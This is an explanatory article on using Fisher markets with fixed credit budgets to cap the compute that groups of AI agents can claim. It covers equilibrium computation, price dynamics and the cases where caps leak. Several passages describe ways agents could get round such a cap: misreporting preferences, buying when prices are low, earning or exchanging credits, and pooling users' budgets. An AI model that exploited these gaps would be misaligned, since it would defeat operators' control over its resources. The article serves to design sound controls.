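# Fisher markets with fixed budgets as a cap on the computing power AI agents can claim

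## What a Fisher market is and why it might limit AI agents

A Fisher market is an economic model in which buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods among themselves, at prices that leave nothing of value unsold. It is named after Irving Fisher, an American economist who worked on price theory in the 1890s. A Fisher market could help limit AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. When many agents share a pool of chips, the pool's operator may want a lasting cap on how much compute (processing capacity of any kind, such as hours on a type of AI chip) a group of them can take. The operator could give the group a fixed number of credits that buy only compute, and market prices would determine how much compute those credits buy.

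A single group of agents can already be very large. In September 2026, OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents work for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the company said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. The agents started on several problems, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company moved agents from the others to this one after an early result made it look promising.

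In that case one company owned the agents and its staff decided where they went. Allocating compute is harder when agents serve different users and request it themselves. Each user's agent does better by grabbing capacity early and keeping it, which makes everyone else's jobs wait. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this competition for scarce chip memory as a tragedy of the commons and looks to pricing for a remedy.

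### Budgets, prices and equilibrium

In *Market Equilibrium Models in Large-Scale Internet Markets*, Kroer and Stier-Moses build the model from buyers, goods, budgets, prices and utility functions. A buyer is any agent, user or team that spends in the market. A good is anything the operator can divide into amounts of any size, such as hours on one type of chip, and its supply is the quantity on offer. Each buyer has a budget, the credits it may spend in one round of the market. Each good has a price in credits per unit, which is the same for all buyers. A buyer's utility function assigns a number to every bundle of goods the buyer might receive, with higher numbers for bundles it values more.

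Write $B_i$ for the budget of buyer $i$, $s_j$ for the supply of good $j$, $p_j$ for its price and $x_{ij}$ for the amount of good $j$ that buyer $i$ gets. The market is in equilibrium when two conditions hold:

1. Every buyer has the best bundle it can afford: $x_i$ maximises $u_i(x_i)$ subject to $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} \le B_i$.
2. The operator hands out no more of any good than exists, $\sum_i x_{ij} \le s_j$, and has nothing left over of any good with a positive price.

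In a simple example, three buyers with budgets of 50, 30 and 20 credits share a pool with a single good, 1,000 chip-hours. Credits have no other use, so the buyers spend them all. At 0.08 credits an hour, they would demand 1,250 hours, more than the pool holds. At 0.125, they would demand 800 and leave 200 unsold. The equilibrium price is 0.1, and the buyers get 500, 300 and 200 hours. Each buyer's fraction of the pool equals its budget share, which is its budget divided by the sum of all budgets. If the first buyer is the group of agents that the operator wants to limit, the group gets half the chip-hours, however much it values additional hours.

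With one good, then, the market divides the good in proportion to budgets, which would be simpler to do directly. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that such markets improve on a plain split only when there are several kinds of resources and users need different things.

Suppose the pool has 100 hours on each of two chip types, X and Y, and two users have 50 credits each. The first user completes three units of work per hour on X and one per hour on Y, while the second completes one per hour on X and three per hour on Y. If the operator gives each user half of the hours on each chip type, each completes 200 units. In the market, both chip types sell at 0.5 credits an hour, the first user buys all of X, the second buys all of Y, and each completes 300 units, 50% more with the same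 budgets and chips. The operator can compute such prices directly, without trial and error, by solving an optimisation problem known as the Eisenberg-Gale programme.

### How buyers value compute

How a buyer spends its budget depends on how well one good can replace another. Three standard utility functions cover the main cases.

With linear utility, goods replace each other at a constant rate. An agent that does three times as much work per hour on a new chip as on an old one has utility $3x_{\text{new}} + x_{\text{old}}$. It spends its whole budget on new chips if they cost less than three times as much as old ones, and on old chips if they cost more. At exactly three times the price, it is indifferent between them. A small change in price can therefore shift all of its demand from one chip to the other.

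Leontief utility describes goods that a buyer needs in fixed proportions. If a job takes one chip-hour and 80 gigabyte-hours of memory, the number of jobs done is the smaller of $x_{\text{chip}}$ and $x_{\text{mem}}/80$. An agent with 10 chip-hours and 400 gigabyte-hours of memory finishes five jobs and leaves half of its chip time unused. The agent therefore buys chip time and memory only in that fixed proportion, and when the price of memory rises, it buys less of both.

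A buyer with Cobb-Douglas utility spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each good, whatever the prices. With $u = x_{\text{chip}}^{0.7}\,x_{\text{mem}}^{0.3}$, an agent spends 70 of every 100 credits on chips and 30 on memory. If the price of chips doubles, the agent gets half as many chip-hours and the same amount of memory.

All three functions belong to one family, in which a single parameter sets how easily goods substitute for one another. In each of them, doubling the bundle doubles the utility. Kroer and Stier-Moses acknowledge that this restriction rules out many possible preferences. Some of those matter for AI. For example, an agent whose model needs eight chips to run gets nothing from four, and none of the three functions can describe that.

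### Why credits, and why someone else has to issue them

Real money would also produce prices, but it would not cap what an agent can claim, because an agent with access to its owner's bank account can bring more money whenever the price rises. Higher prices can also increase supply. *Incentive Engineering*, a chapter from a 1988 book on computing as an economy, argues that in an open system with real currency, the long-run price of processor time will follow the outside cost of adding processors, since owners can profit by installing more whenever the price is well above that cost. Nobody can bring in more credits from outside, and no chip supplier accepts them, so prices in credits reflect only how scarce each good is inside the pool.

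Credits also change how buyers behave. An advertiser keeps any money it does not spend, so it stops buying when an advertisement costs more than it is worth. Leftover credits are worth nothing to a buyer in a Fisher market, so it has no such reason to hold back. This is why the three buyers in the example above spent their whole budgets.

The budget must come from outside the market, as a simpler system shows. Many computers divide their time by proportional share, where each user has a weight and gets a share of the time equal to that weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose two users can each choose their own weight, from 1 to 10. A higher weight brings more compute whatever the other user picks, so both pick 10 and each gets half. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium need not be good for anyone,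 and here the users get equal shares even when one has an urgent job and the other is only tidying up files.

*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* simulated the problem with ten users who shared one server and had tasks with deadlines. When users gave every task the maximum weight, the value of the work done fell to zero as the load saturated the server, because the server spent its time on tasks that missed their deadlines. When users instead had a fixed income of one credit per second and had to choose which tasks to spend it on, the system stayed about as productive as it was with users who stated their true priorities without any incentive to do so. The simulation was preliminary, and its users followed simple programmed rules and did not look for ways around the market, as a capable agent might.

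A Fisher market equilibrium assumes that buyers take prices as given, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each participant takes the others' strategies as given and accounts for everything its own choice changes, including prices. A buyer large enough to move prices may therefore gain by stating false preferences, even where the market equilibrium looks stable.

A budget can also grow if buyers can earn. In the general theory of competitive markets, participants bring goods to sell, and those goods determine how much they can spend. In the Fisher market, as Elokda and colleagues describe it, the resources are public or belong to a central owner, and the artificial currency represents each user's right of access. If an agent could sell data or finished work to other agents for credits, the most productive agents would have the most to spend, and the budget set by the operator would be a starting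 balance rather than a limit.

### Origins

Fisher was interested in the theory of prices. Brainard and Scarf's *How to Compute Equilibrium Prices in 1891* recounts that his doctoral thesis, submitted to Yale in 1891, contained a complete mathematical model of market equilibrium and a hydraulic apparatus for calculating the prices. A later printing of Fisher's *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* opens with a picture of a physical model of the apparatus from 1893.

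The modern way of computing the equilibrium came from work by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who in 1959 were studying how to pool the beliefs of people who bet on horses. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* reviews this history. In pari-mutuel betting, the track collects all the stakes and shares them among the winners, so the odds on a horse depend on how much money people have bet on it. Each bettor has a fixed stake and an opinion about every horse. This is a Fisher market with linear utilities if we treat stakes as budgets, horses as goods and the money on each horse as its price. Eisenberg extended the result to a much wider class of utilities in 1961.

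Researchers were proposing markets for computer time by 1988 at the latest, but few people built one. In 2005, *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* found no system for market-based allocation that anyone could buy or download. At least one large market now exists. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a credit market that Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand AI chips, though the buyers are teams within the company.

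### Equal budgets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that users will have AI agents of unequal ability, and that the better agents may win every contest over shared resources. They propose giving each user the same amount of a virtual currency. The agents would bid on their users' behalf for computing power, proprietary data, specialised tools and high-priority slots for running tasks, and the bids would set the prices.

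The standard of fairness is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which an allocation passes if no user would prefer someone else's bundle, together with that person's unspent currency, to their own. Tomašev and colleagues consider an auction, but a Fisher market with equal budgets also passes the test. Everyone faces the same prices with the same budget, so each buyer could have afforded any other buyer's bundle and chose its own. Economists call this competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. The Wharton School has used it to allocate places on courses, according to *PDHCG* (2025), a paper on computing very large market equilibria.

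Equal budgets can treat users fairly, but they don't reliably limit how much a group of agents controls. If 40 of 100 users hand their spending to agents in the group, the group controls 40% of the credits. If another 40 users do the same, it controls 80%, although nobody's budget has changed. An operator who wants to hold the group to 20% has to limit the combined budget of all its agents.

Tomašev and colleagues caution that equal currency may not offset an unequal start, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. This is a bigger problem for fairness than for a cap on compute, since skill at bidding does not create credits, though a skilled agent may still get more compute for each credit. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the scheme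 accounts only for people who take part, and that people who have no agent, or do not want one bidding for them, would need some other arrangement.

Two further ideas in *Virtual Agent Economies* are hard to reconcile with a fixed budget. Agents whose contributions prove useful could charge more for their services, in virtual or even real currency. People might also exchange agent currency for ordinary money, which would let them secure a compute budget. Tomašev and colleagues want rules for such exchange, possibly with human oversight, because they think it could undermine the separation between the agents' economy and the wider one. The more direct danger for a limit on compute is that either route lets a group spend more than the operator gave it.

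No published study appears to have tested a Fisher market as a way to limit how much compute AI agents acquire. In one of the nearest experiments, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents that all ran on a small Gemini model traded in a simulated market for news research. They recovered 82% of the accuracy gain that a stronger Gemini model offered, at about a tenth of its cost, including the cost of the model that assessed the market's work. The experiment did not test whether the market could keep a group of agents within a set limit on compute.

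## Computing equilibrium prices with the Eisenberg-Gale programme

The Eisenberg-Gale programme finds a Fisher market's equilibrium by choosing an allocation, and prices do not appear in it. The operator solves

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_i B_i \log u_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le s_j \ \text{ for every good } j.$$

To solve the programme, the operator has to know the supplies, the budgets and every buyer's utility function, so agents have to report how much each kind of compute is worth to them. The solution also gives the equilibrium price of each good, which is the multiplier on that good's supply constraint. The multiplier measures how fast the maximum would rise if the pool had slightly more of the good.

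### Why the logarithm and the budget weights

Utility has no natural unit, and the logarithms in the objective keep the best allocation from depending on the scale each agent uses. Suppose agent A values a unit of chip type G at 3 and a unit of chip type T at 1, while agent B values them at 2 and 1. If A doubles its numbers to 6 and 2, the objective rises by $B_A \log 2$ whatever the allocation, so the best allocation stays the same. Maximising the sum of utilities would be simpler, but the result would depend on the scale. With the original numbers, the sum is largest when A gets all of G, and it makes no difference who gets T. With A's numbers doubled, the sum is largest when A gets everything, although A still values G three times as much as T.

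The budget weights make the outcome depend on credits, not on the number of accounts. *Matching Markets* (Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria, 2021) requires that if a buyer is split into two buyers who have the same preferences and share the original budget, the two should get the same total as the original buyer. If an agent with 60 credits and utility $u$ becomes two agents with 30 credits and half the bundle each, they contribute $2 \times 30 \log(u/2)$ to the objective, which is $60 \log u$ minus a constant. Without the weights, the two accounts would count for twice as much as one.

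Maximising this weighted sum is the same as maximising Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities weighted by their budgets. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) describes it as a compromise between maximising the average utility, which can leave some buyers with nothing, and maximising the lowest utility, which can waste a great deal to help the worst-off buyer. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the programme gives every buyer something of value whenever that is possible.

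### Why the multipliers are prices

Take linear utilities, $u_i = \sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij}$, where $v_{ij}$ is the value of one unit of good $j$ to buyer $i$. Attach a multiplier $p_j \ge 0$ to each supply constraint and write the Lagrangian:

$$L = \sum_i B_i \log\Big(\sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij}\Big) - \sum_j p_j \Big(\sum_i x_{ij} - s_j\Big).$$

Now give buyer $i$ slightly more of good $j$. The first term rises at the rate $B_i v_{ij}/u_i$, and the second takes away $p_j$. At the maximum no such change can help, so

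$$\frac{B_i v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \quad \text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

Equality must hold for goods the buyer receives, because otherwise taking a little away would raise $L$. The price $p_j$ can be positive only if good $j$ is sold out, since extra supply of a good with leftovers would not increase the objective. The objective is concave, so any feasible allocation that meets these conditions is a maximum.

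Rearranging the inequality gives $v_{ij}/p_j \le u_i/B_i$. If we read $p_j$ as a price, the left side is the value buyer $i$ gets per credit spent on good $j$. Every good the buyer purchases gives the same value per credit, and no other good gives more. A buyer with linear utility would choose this kind of bundle at those prices.

The programme has no budget constraint, yet every buyer spends exactly its budget. For goods the buyer receives, $p_j x_{ij} = B_i v_{ij} x_{ij} / u_i$, and adding these up gives

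$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = \frac{B_i}{u_i} \sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij} = B_i.$$

If every good has at least one buyer who wants it, the total value of the pool at equilibrium prices equals the total number of credits. An operator can use this to quickly check any set of proposed prices.

The same argument in reverse shows that every market equilibrium solves the programme. The equilibrium utilities are unique because the logarithm is strictly concave, so averaging two solutions with different utilities would give a higher objective value than either. The prices are also unique, since $p_j = B_i v_{ij}/u_i$ for any buyer $i$ of good $j$.

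Equilibrium prices are unique, but the allocation may not be. If two agents both value a G chip at twice a T chip, they can trade one G for two T and both remain equally well off. An operator who counts a group's G chips could then get different totals at the same prices. *Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics* (Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan, 2023) shows that this can happen only if some product of the buyers' values exactly equals another such product. Otherwise the allocation is unique, and with $n$ buyers and $m$ goods there are at most $n+m-1$ pairs in which a buyer purchases a good. With many agents and few chip types, most agents therefore buy only one type.

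### Two agents and two chip types

In the example with agents A and B, the pool holds one unit each of G and T. A has 60 credits and values of (3, 1) for G and T. B has 40 credits and values of (2, 1).

A likes G relatively more than B does, but it is not an equilibrium for A to buy all of G and B to buy all of T. The prices would then be 60 for G and 40 for T. At those prices, B gets $2/60 = 0.033$ of value per credit from G and only $1/40 = 0.025$ from T, so B would want G instead.

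Suppose then that B buys some of both G and T. They must give B the same value per credit, $2/p_G = 1/p_T$, so G costs twice as much as T. The prices must add up to 100, the total number of credits, which gives $p_G = 66.7$ and $p_T = 33.3$. A gets more value per credit from G, so A spends all 60 credits on it and buys 0.9 units. B gets the other 0.1 units of G and all of T.

| Agent | Chip type | Value per unit | Price | Value per credit | Amount | Credits spent |
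|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | 3 | 66.7 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 60 |
| A | T | 1 | 33.3 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| B | G | 2 | 66.7 | 0.030 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| B | T | 1 | 33.3 | 0.030 | 1 | 33.3 |

Every condition holds. Both chip types sell out, A spends 60 credits, and B spends 40. A buys only the chip type that gives it more value per credit. B buys both because they give it equal value per credit. The utilities are $u_A = 3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ and $u_B = 2 \times 0.1 + 1 = 1.2$, so $u_A/B_A = 0.045$ and $u_B/B_B = 0.030$, which match the table.

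If the operator had instead split each chip type 60:40, A's utility would have been 2.4 and B's would still have been 1.2. The market therefore makes A better off without making B worse off. It also gives A 90% of G for 60% of the credits, so an agent's share of the budget can differ from its share of a chip type.

Finding equilibrium prices in larger markets requires a computer. For linear utilities, Xu and colleagues describe exact algorithms that start with prices low enough that buyers have credits left over, then raise the prices of the goods those buyers want until no credits are left. The fastest one they cite takes on the order of $(n+m)^4 \log(n+m)$ arithmetic steps, however large the budgets and values are.

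### Raising prices where demand exceeds supply

The operator can also find the prices without learning anyone's utility function. It announces prices, each agent replies with the bundle it would buy, and the operator raises the price of every good in excess demand and lowers the price of every good in excess supply:

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \eta \, z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is demand minus supply and $\eta$ is a step size that the operator picks. Economists call this tâtonnement, and Léon Walras described it in 1874. It is closely related to the programme. Every maximisation problem of this kind has a dual, a minimisation problem over the multipliers, and the slope of the dual in the direction of $p_j$ is supply minus demand. Adjusting prices in this way is the same as walking downhill on the dual.

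In the example, suppose both prices start at 50 and the step is 10. Both agents want only G, and together they ask for two units, so G rises to 60 and T falls to 40. Both still want only G, and the next prices are 66.7 and 30. T is now slightly too cheap, so B moves all 40 credits to T and asks for 1.33 units of it. After this, the prices oscillate around the equilibrium. For them to settle, B would have to put 6.7 credits into G and 33.3 into T, but B is indifferent between the two at the equilibrium prices, so the prices don't determine how it divides its budget.

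*Balancing the Robustness and Convergence of Tatonnement* (Cole and Tao, 2019) gives an example in which prices never settle. One buyer with two credits values two goods equally. It spends everything on the cheaper good, whose price then rises while the other's falls until the two prices have swapped, and the cycle repeats.

This trouble arises only, or almost only, with linear utilities. According to *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023), the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds when buyers need goods in fixed proportions, and by a constant factor each round for the standard utilities between that case and the linear one. The guarantee does not hold for linear utilities, where a tiny price change can move a buyer's whole budget.

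An operator can use approximate prices, however. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, proved that with a small enough step, prices move quickly to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stay there, and that smaller steps give a smaller neighbourhood. Smaller steps also take more rounds. In the example, their condition allows steps below 0.625. With a step of 0.6, prices that start at 50 need about 30 rounds to come within 5% of equilibrium.

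Cole and Tao also get fast approximate convergence for large markets in which only a small part of the spending on any good moves when prices change slightly. This condition is plausible when there are many buyers with varied preferences, but much less so for a pool of AI agents that run copies of the same model on similar work, because they would all switch chips at the same price.

### Re-bidding in proportion to utility

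While prices adjust, demand and supply do not match, so the operator cannot hand out chips until the process ends. Proportional response avoids this. Each agent divides its budget into bids $b_{ij}$, one for each good. With one unit of each good, the price of a good is the sum of the bids on it, and each agent receives the fraction $x_{ij} = b_{ij}/p_j$. In the next round, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the utility that each good has just given it:

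$$b_{ij} \leftarrow B_i \, \frac{v_{ij} x_{ij}}{u_i}.$$

Every good sells in every round, and no agent spends more than its budget. An agent only has to measure how much useful work it got from each type of chip, without solving an optimisation problem or telling the operator its values. It must start with a positive bid on every good it might want, because under this rule a bid of zero stays at zero.

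Suppose A and B start by splitting their budgets evenly between G and T. Both prices are 50, and A gets 60% of each chip type. A gets three quarters of its utility from G, so it next bids 45 on G and 15 on T. B gets two thirds of its utility from G, so it bids 26.7 on G and 13.3 on T. The price of G rises to 71.7 and the price of T falls to 28.3, then the gap slowly narrows. After ten re-bids, the prices are 69.1 and 30.9, and A gets 83% of G. After 20, they are 67.1 and 32.9, and A gets 89%.

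The rule began as a protocol for trading bandwidth on file-sharing networks. Birnbaum, Devanur and Xiao (2011), in *Distributed Algorithms via Gradient Descent for Fisher Markets*, showed that it works in linear markets because it is a form of gradient descent on a second optimisation problem with the same equilibria. The variables in that problem are the amounts that buyers spend. If budgets add up to 1 and buyers start with even bids, the gap between the problem's current and best values after $t$ rounds is at most $\log(mn)/t$. The rule does not require anyone to choose a step size. Zhang (2011), in *Proportional response dynamics in the Fisher market*, proved much faster convergence when goods are imperfect substitutes.

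All these results assume that buyers re-bid at the same moment, which agents on separate jobs will not do. Kolumbus and colleagues removed the assumption for linear markets. In their model, an adversary decides at every step which buyers update, and its only obligation is to let each buyer update at least once every $T$ steps. The prices still converge to the equilibrium prices, and the bids approach the set of equilibrium bids. The proof uses a potential function, a single number computed from all the bids:

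$$\Phi(b) = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij} \ln v_{ij} + \sum_j p_j (1 - \ln p_j).$$

The potential function is largest exactly at the market equilibria. It increases whenever any set of buyers applies the bid-update rule, unless the rule leaves their bids unchanged, so the market cannot cycle under any update schedule.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 300 random markets with ten buyers and ten goods, in which one buyer updated at a time. Most converged quickly, but a minority took much longer. They left open whether the market still converges when message delays cause agents to respond to old prices. They also assume that buyers follow the rule. An agent that anticipates its own effect on prices may prefer other bids, just as an agent facing the programme may prefer to report false values.

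Later work has shown that the rule converges in a wider range of markets. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) proves convergence when buyers divide their budgets among several sub-markets, each with its own automated bidding, which might suit compute spread over several data centres. In *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025) extended the rule to some utilities that the Eisenberg-Gale programme does not cover, under which a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others.

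### What the programme needs

Kroer and Stier-Moses state the conditions under which the programme's solution is an equilibrium. Goods must be divisible, and some allocation must give every buyer positive utility. Utilities must be continuous, non-negative, concave and homogeneous (doubling the bundle doubles the utility). Under these conditions the programme has a maximum, so an equilibrium exists. Linear, Leontief and Cobb-Douglas utility functions qualify.

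Concavity means that each extra unit of compute is worth no more to an agent than the one before. Without concavity, an allocation could meet the optimality conditions and still be far from the best.

Homogeneity of the utility functions ensures that each agent spends exactly its budget at the programme's prices. If an agent has some value even without compute, with $u = 1 + x$ for a single good, the programme sets $p = B/(1+x)$. The agent then pays $px = Bx/(1+x)$, which is less than its budget $B$. It would want to buy more at that price, so $p$ is not an equilibrium price.

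Equilibria also exist in some markets that don't meet the Eisenberg-Gale programme's conditions. Xu and colleagues give a proof that relies mainly on demand changing continuously with prices. The general method behind the proof does not lead to a fast algorithm, though, so the operator of such a market may know that equilibrium prices exist but be unable to find them.

### Jobs that need a whole block of chips

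Suppose the pool is one server with eight chips, and two agents with 50 credits each run models that need all eight. Both agents want the server at any price up to 50 credits and neither can afford it above that, so no price makes demand equal supply and the market has no equilibrium. If the operator solved the programme as though the server could be split, each agent would get four chips, too few to run its model.

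Selling hours on the whole server solves part of the problem, because each agent can have the server half the time. This doesn't help an agent whose job must run without interruption for longer than its share.

A market with many indivisible blocks sometimes has an equilibrium, but Xu and colleagues report that deciding whether it does is NP-hard even for three buyers, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. They also describe an approximate remedy by the economist Eric Budish, who proved that small differences between nearly equal budgets always allow an approximate equilibrium, even when buyers have complicated preferences over bundles. In the server example, budgets of 51 and 49 would allow a price of 50, at which only one agent can buy.

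The mismatch between supply and demand, measured as the square root of the summed squares over all goods, is at most $\sqrt{km}/2$, where $k$ is the largest number of items in a bundle and $m$ is the number of goods. For four chip types and bundles of up to four blocks, the bound is two blocks. It does not grow with the number of agents, so an error of this size is trivial in a pool of thousands of blocks but serious in a pool of five. These prices can be very hard to compute.

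### Demand with an upper limit

An agent may have a limited amount of work to do. *Computing Equilibria in Markets with Budget-Additive Utilities* (Bei, Garg and colleagues, 2016) studies buyers whose utility is linear up to a cap and flat after it. Suppose agent A in the example has a cap of 1.5, which it reaches with half a unit of G. The old allocation is still an equilibrium, because A loses nothing by spending all its credits. But A then holds 0.9 units of G and uses only 0.5, and B could have used the other 0.4.

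Bei and colleagues fix this by adding the constraint $u_i \le c_i$ to the programme, where $c_i$ is buyer $i$'s cap. In the example, A gets 0.5 units of G, and B gets the other half and all of T. The prices fall to 40 for G and 20 for T, B's utility rises from 1.2 to 2, and A spends only 20 of its 60 credits. Under the new programme, utilities are again unique and no buyer can gain without another losing. Buyers below their caps still spend everything, but buyers at their caps can have credits left over, and the operator has to decide what happens to those credits.

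Equilibrium prices may no longer be unique. In one example, two identical buyers with five credits each both reach their caps, and any common price from 0 to 5 supports the outcome. If agents have separate limits for each good, such as at most 100 hours on each chip type, even finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

In the version of Google's AI chip market that Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, a team has a separate budget $B$ and a separate limit $d$ for each resource, so at price $p$ it asks for the smaller of $d$ and $B/p$. Its demand for one resource does not depend on the prices of the others. Some supply belongs to particular divisions, and some resources can substitute for others. Deng and colleagues think no single programme of the Eisenberg-Gale type can describe a market with these features.

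Deng and colleagues instead solve a series of easier problems, in which teams have no limits but do have "virtual budgets". In a simple example, buyers with 50, 30 and 20 credits share the previous section's pool of 1,000 chip-hours, but the first now wants at most 300 hours. With the full budgets, the price is 0.1 credits an hour, so 300 hours cost 30 credits. The operator cuts the first buyer's virtual budget to 30 and recomputes. The price falls to 0.08, and 300 hours now cost 24 credits. After a few more rounds, the price settles at about 0.071. The first buyer gets its 300 hours for 21.4 credits, and the other two get 420 and 280 hours. On four sets of data from Google's market, Deng and colleagues found that the remaining mismatches between payments and allocations shrank towards zero in the same way.

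## What a budget limits and what it leaves open

Suppose that every agent reports its preferences honestly and takes prices as given. A budget then limits a group's spending exactly. If the group $S$ has $B_S$ credits in a round,

$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_j p_j x_{ij} \le B_S,$$

whatever the prices are. The group's compute is less certain, because credits buy more when prices are low. It depends on everything that moves prices, including how much compute outsiders (buyers who are not in the group) want.

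An operator also has to choose between a share cap, which limits the group's fraction of all compute, and a quantity cap, which limits the amount it gets. In a pool of 100 chips, a group with 20 chips is at the limit of both a 20% share cap and a 20-chip quantity cap. If the pool doubles and the group keeps its 20% share, it will have 40 chips, which still meets the share cap but exceeds the quantity cap.

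The budget works best as a cap when there is a single good that everyone wants more of, because the group's share of that good then equals its share of the credits. If the group holds $B_S$ of the $B$ credits and the supply is $s$ chips, it gets $(B_S/B)\,s$ chips, so 20 of 100 credits buy 20 of 100 chips.

### Several chip types

When a pool has several goods and all buyers spend all their credits, a group with 40% of the credits holds 40% of the pool's value at equilibrium prices, but it may hold a very different fraction of the machines. In the two-chip example, agent B had 40 of the 100 credits and bought 0.1 units of G and all of T, which is 1.1 of the 2 machines, or 55%.

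The gap can be much wider. Suppose a pool has 10 new chips and 90 old ones, and the outsiders' jobs run only on new chips. The outsiders spend their 80 credits on the new chips, at 8 credits each. If the group values a new chip at no more than 36 old ones, it spends its 20 credits on all 90 old chips, at about 0.22 each, and gets nine tenths of the machines with a fifth of the credits.

Counting machines is a poor measure when some are much faster than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute the largest AI developers use, converts all chips into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Let $w_j$ be the compute in one unit of good $j$, measured in some common unit of this kind, and let $W = \sum_j w_j s_j$ be the compute in the whole pool. The group cannot get more than its budget times the most compute that any good offers per credit.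 Therefore

$$\text{group's share of compute} \;\le\; \frac{B_S}{B} \times \frac{\max_j\, w_j/p_j}{W/B}.$$

The last fraction is the compute per credit of the cheapest chip type divided by the pool's average. If the operator counts G and T equally, T gives 0.03 machines per credit and the average is 0.02, so the bound for B is 40% × 1.5 = 60%. If the operator counts a G chip as two T chips, both types give the same compute per credit, and B's share is exactly 40%. A budget share is therefore sure to equal a share of compute only when market prices are proportional to the operator's weights. Prices depend on what buyers want, so they often won't match those weights.

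The budget share does guarantee a minimum. B can always buy 40% of each chip type for exactly 40 credits, so it never ends up with a bundle it likes less. *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division* (2021) proves a long-run version of this guarantee for markets where goods arrive one at a time. The fairness theorem in *Quota Marketplace* also guarantees a minimum, for one type of chip whose price varies over time. A team that pays at most $f$ times the average price gets at least $1/f$ of its fair share. By the same arithmetic, a team that spends its whole budget at half the average price gets twice its fair share. Agents that can wait for cheap hours could do this regularly.

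One way to close the gap between chip types is to give each type its own credits, as Deng and colleagues do in their model. If B had 40% of the credits for G and 40% of those for T, it would get 40% of each type when demand is high. But A and B would then split each type 60:40, and A would lose its gain from trade.

### When outsiders want little

In a pool of 100 identical chips and 100 credits, the group has 20 credits and could use any number of chips. The outsiders have the other 80 credits but only enough work for 30 chips.

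At a price of 1, the outsiders take 30 chips, the group takes 20, and 50 are left over. The price therefore falls until $30 + 20/p = 100$, which gives $p \approx 0.29$. The group gets 70 chips, and the outsiders keep 71 of their credits.

Cutting the group's budget does not help. With a single credit, the group would drive the price down to 1/70 and still get 70 chips. If outsiders want $D$ chips and the group's demand has no limit, the group gets

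$$\max\left(\frac{B_S}{B}\,s,\; s - D\right).$$

With 20 credits, the group is limited to 20 chips only while outsiders want at least 80. If the group wanted just 60 chips, total demand would be 90, less than the supply. Google's system would then set the price to zero, and the group would get its 60 chips free.

These results assume that satisfied buyers keep their spare credits. The model of Bei and colleagues also has an equilibrium in which the outsiders spend all 80 credits on 80 chips and leave 50 of those chips unused. The price would then be 1, and the group would get 20 chips.

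Market designers usually rule out the wasteful equilibrium. In *New Convex Programs for Fisher's Market Model and its Generalizations* (2016), a buyer reaches its limit at the lowest cost and keeps the rest of its money. *Satiation in Fisher Markets and Approximation of Nash Social Welfare* (2017) calls such demand "thrifty and modest". Teams in Google's market also buy no more than they need. These rules keep chips in use, but they also leave the surplus to whoever still wants it, which may be the group the operator is trying to restrict.

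How often this happens depends on the pool. The engineers behind Google's market describe AI chips as very scarce, and their proofs assume that demand at least equals supply in every round. Even in that market, a new chip type started at a very low price because few teams had adapted their work to it. The price then rose exponentially until it nearly matched that of a comparable older chip. Meanwhile, a few credits bought many chips, and agents that can rewrite their code quickly would be well placed to buy during such periods.

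### When the pool grows

If supply doubles from 100 to 200 chips and everyone still wants more, the price halves. The group can then buy 40 chips instead of 20, even though no budgets or behaviour have changed. It stays within a 20% share cap because the pool has also doubled, but it has twice as many chips as a 20-chip cap would allow.

This would not appear in the credit accounts, because Google can add or withdraw hundreds of thousands of chips without adjusting anyone's balance, which *Quota Marketplace* counts as a strength of credits. Throughout one ten-week period, chips borrowed from safety reserves and early deliveries increased the market's capacity by about 25% or more.

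Over a few years the effect is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fixed 20% share of that compute would have grown from about 21,000 H100 equivalents to 349,000. Epoch AI also estimates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at once. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months.

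The right cap depends on the worry. If the operator fears that the group will crowd out everyone else, a share cap fits. If a certain amount of compute is enough to do harm, however large the rest of the pool is, the operator needs a quantity cap. To hold the group to $Q$ chips with a budget alone, the operator would have to set

$$B_S = B_O\,\frac{Q}{s-Q},$$

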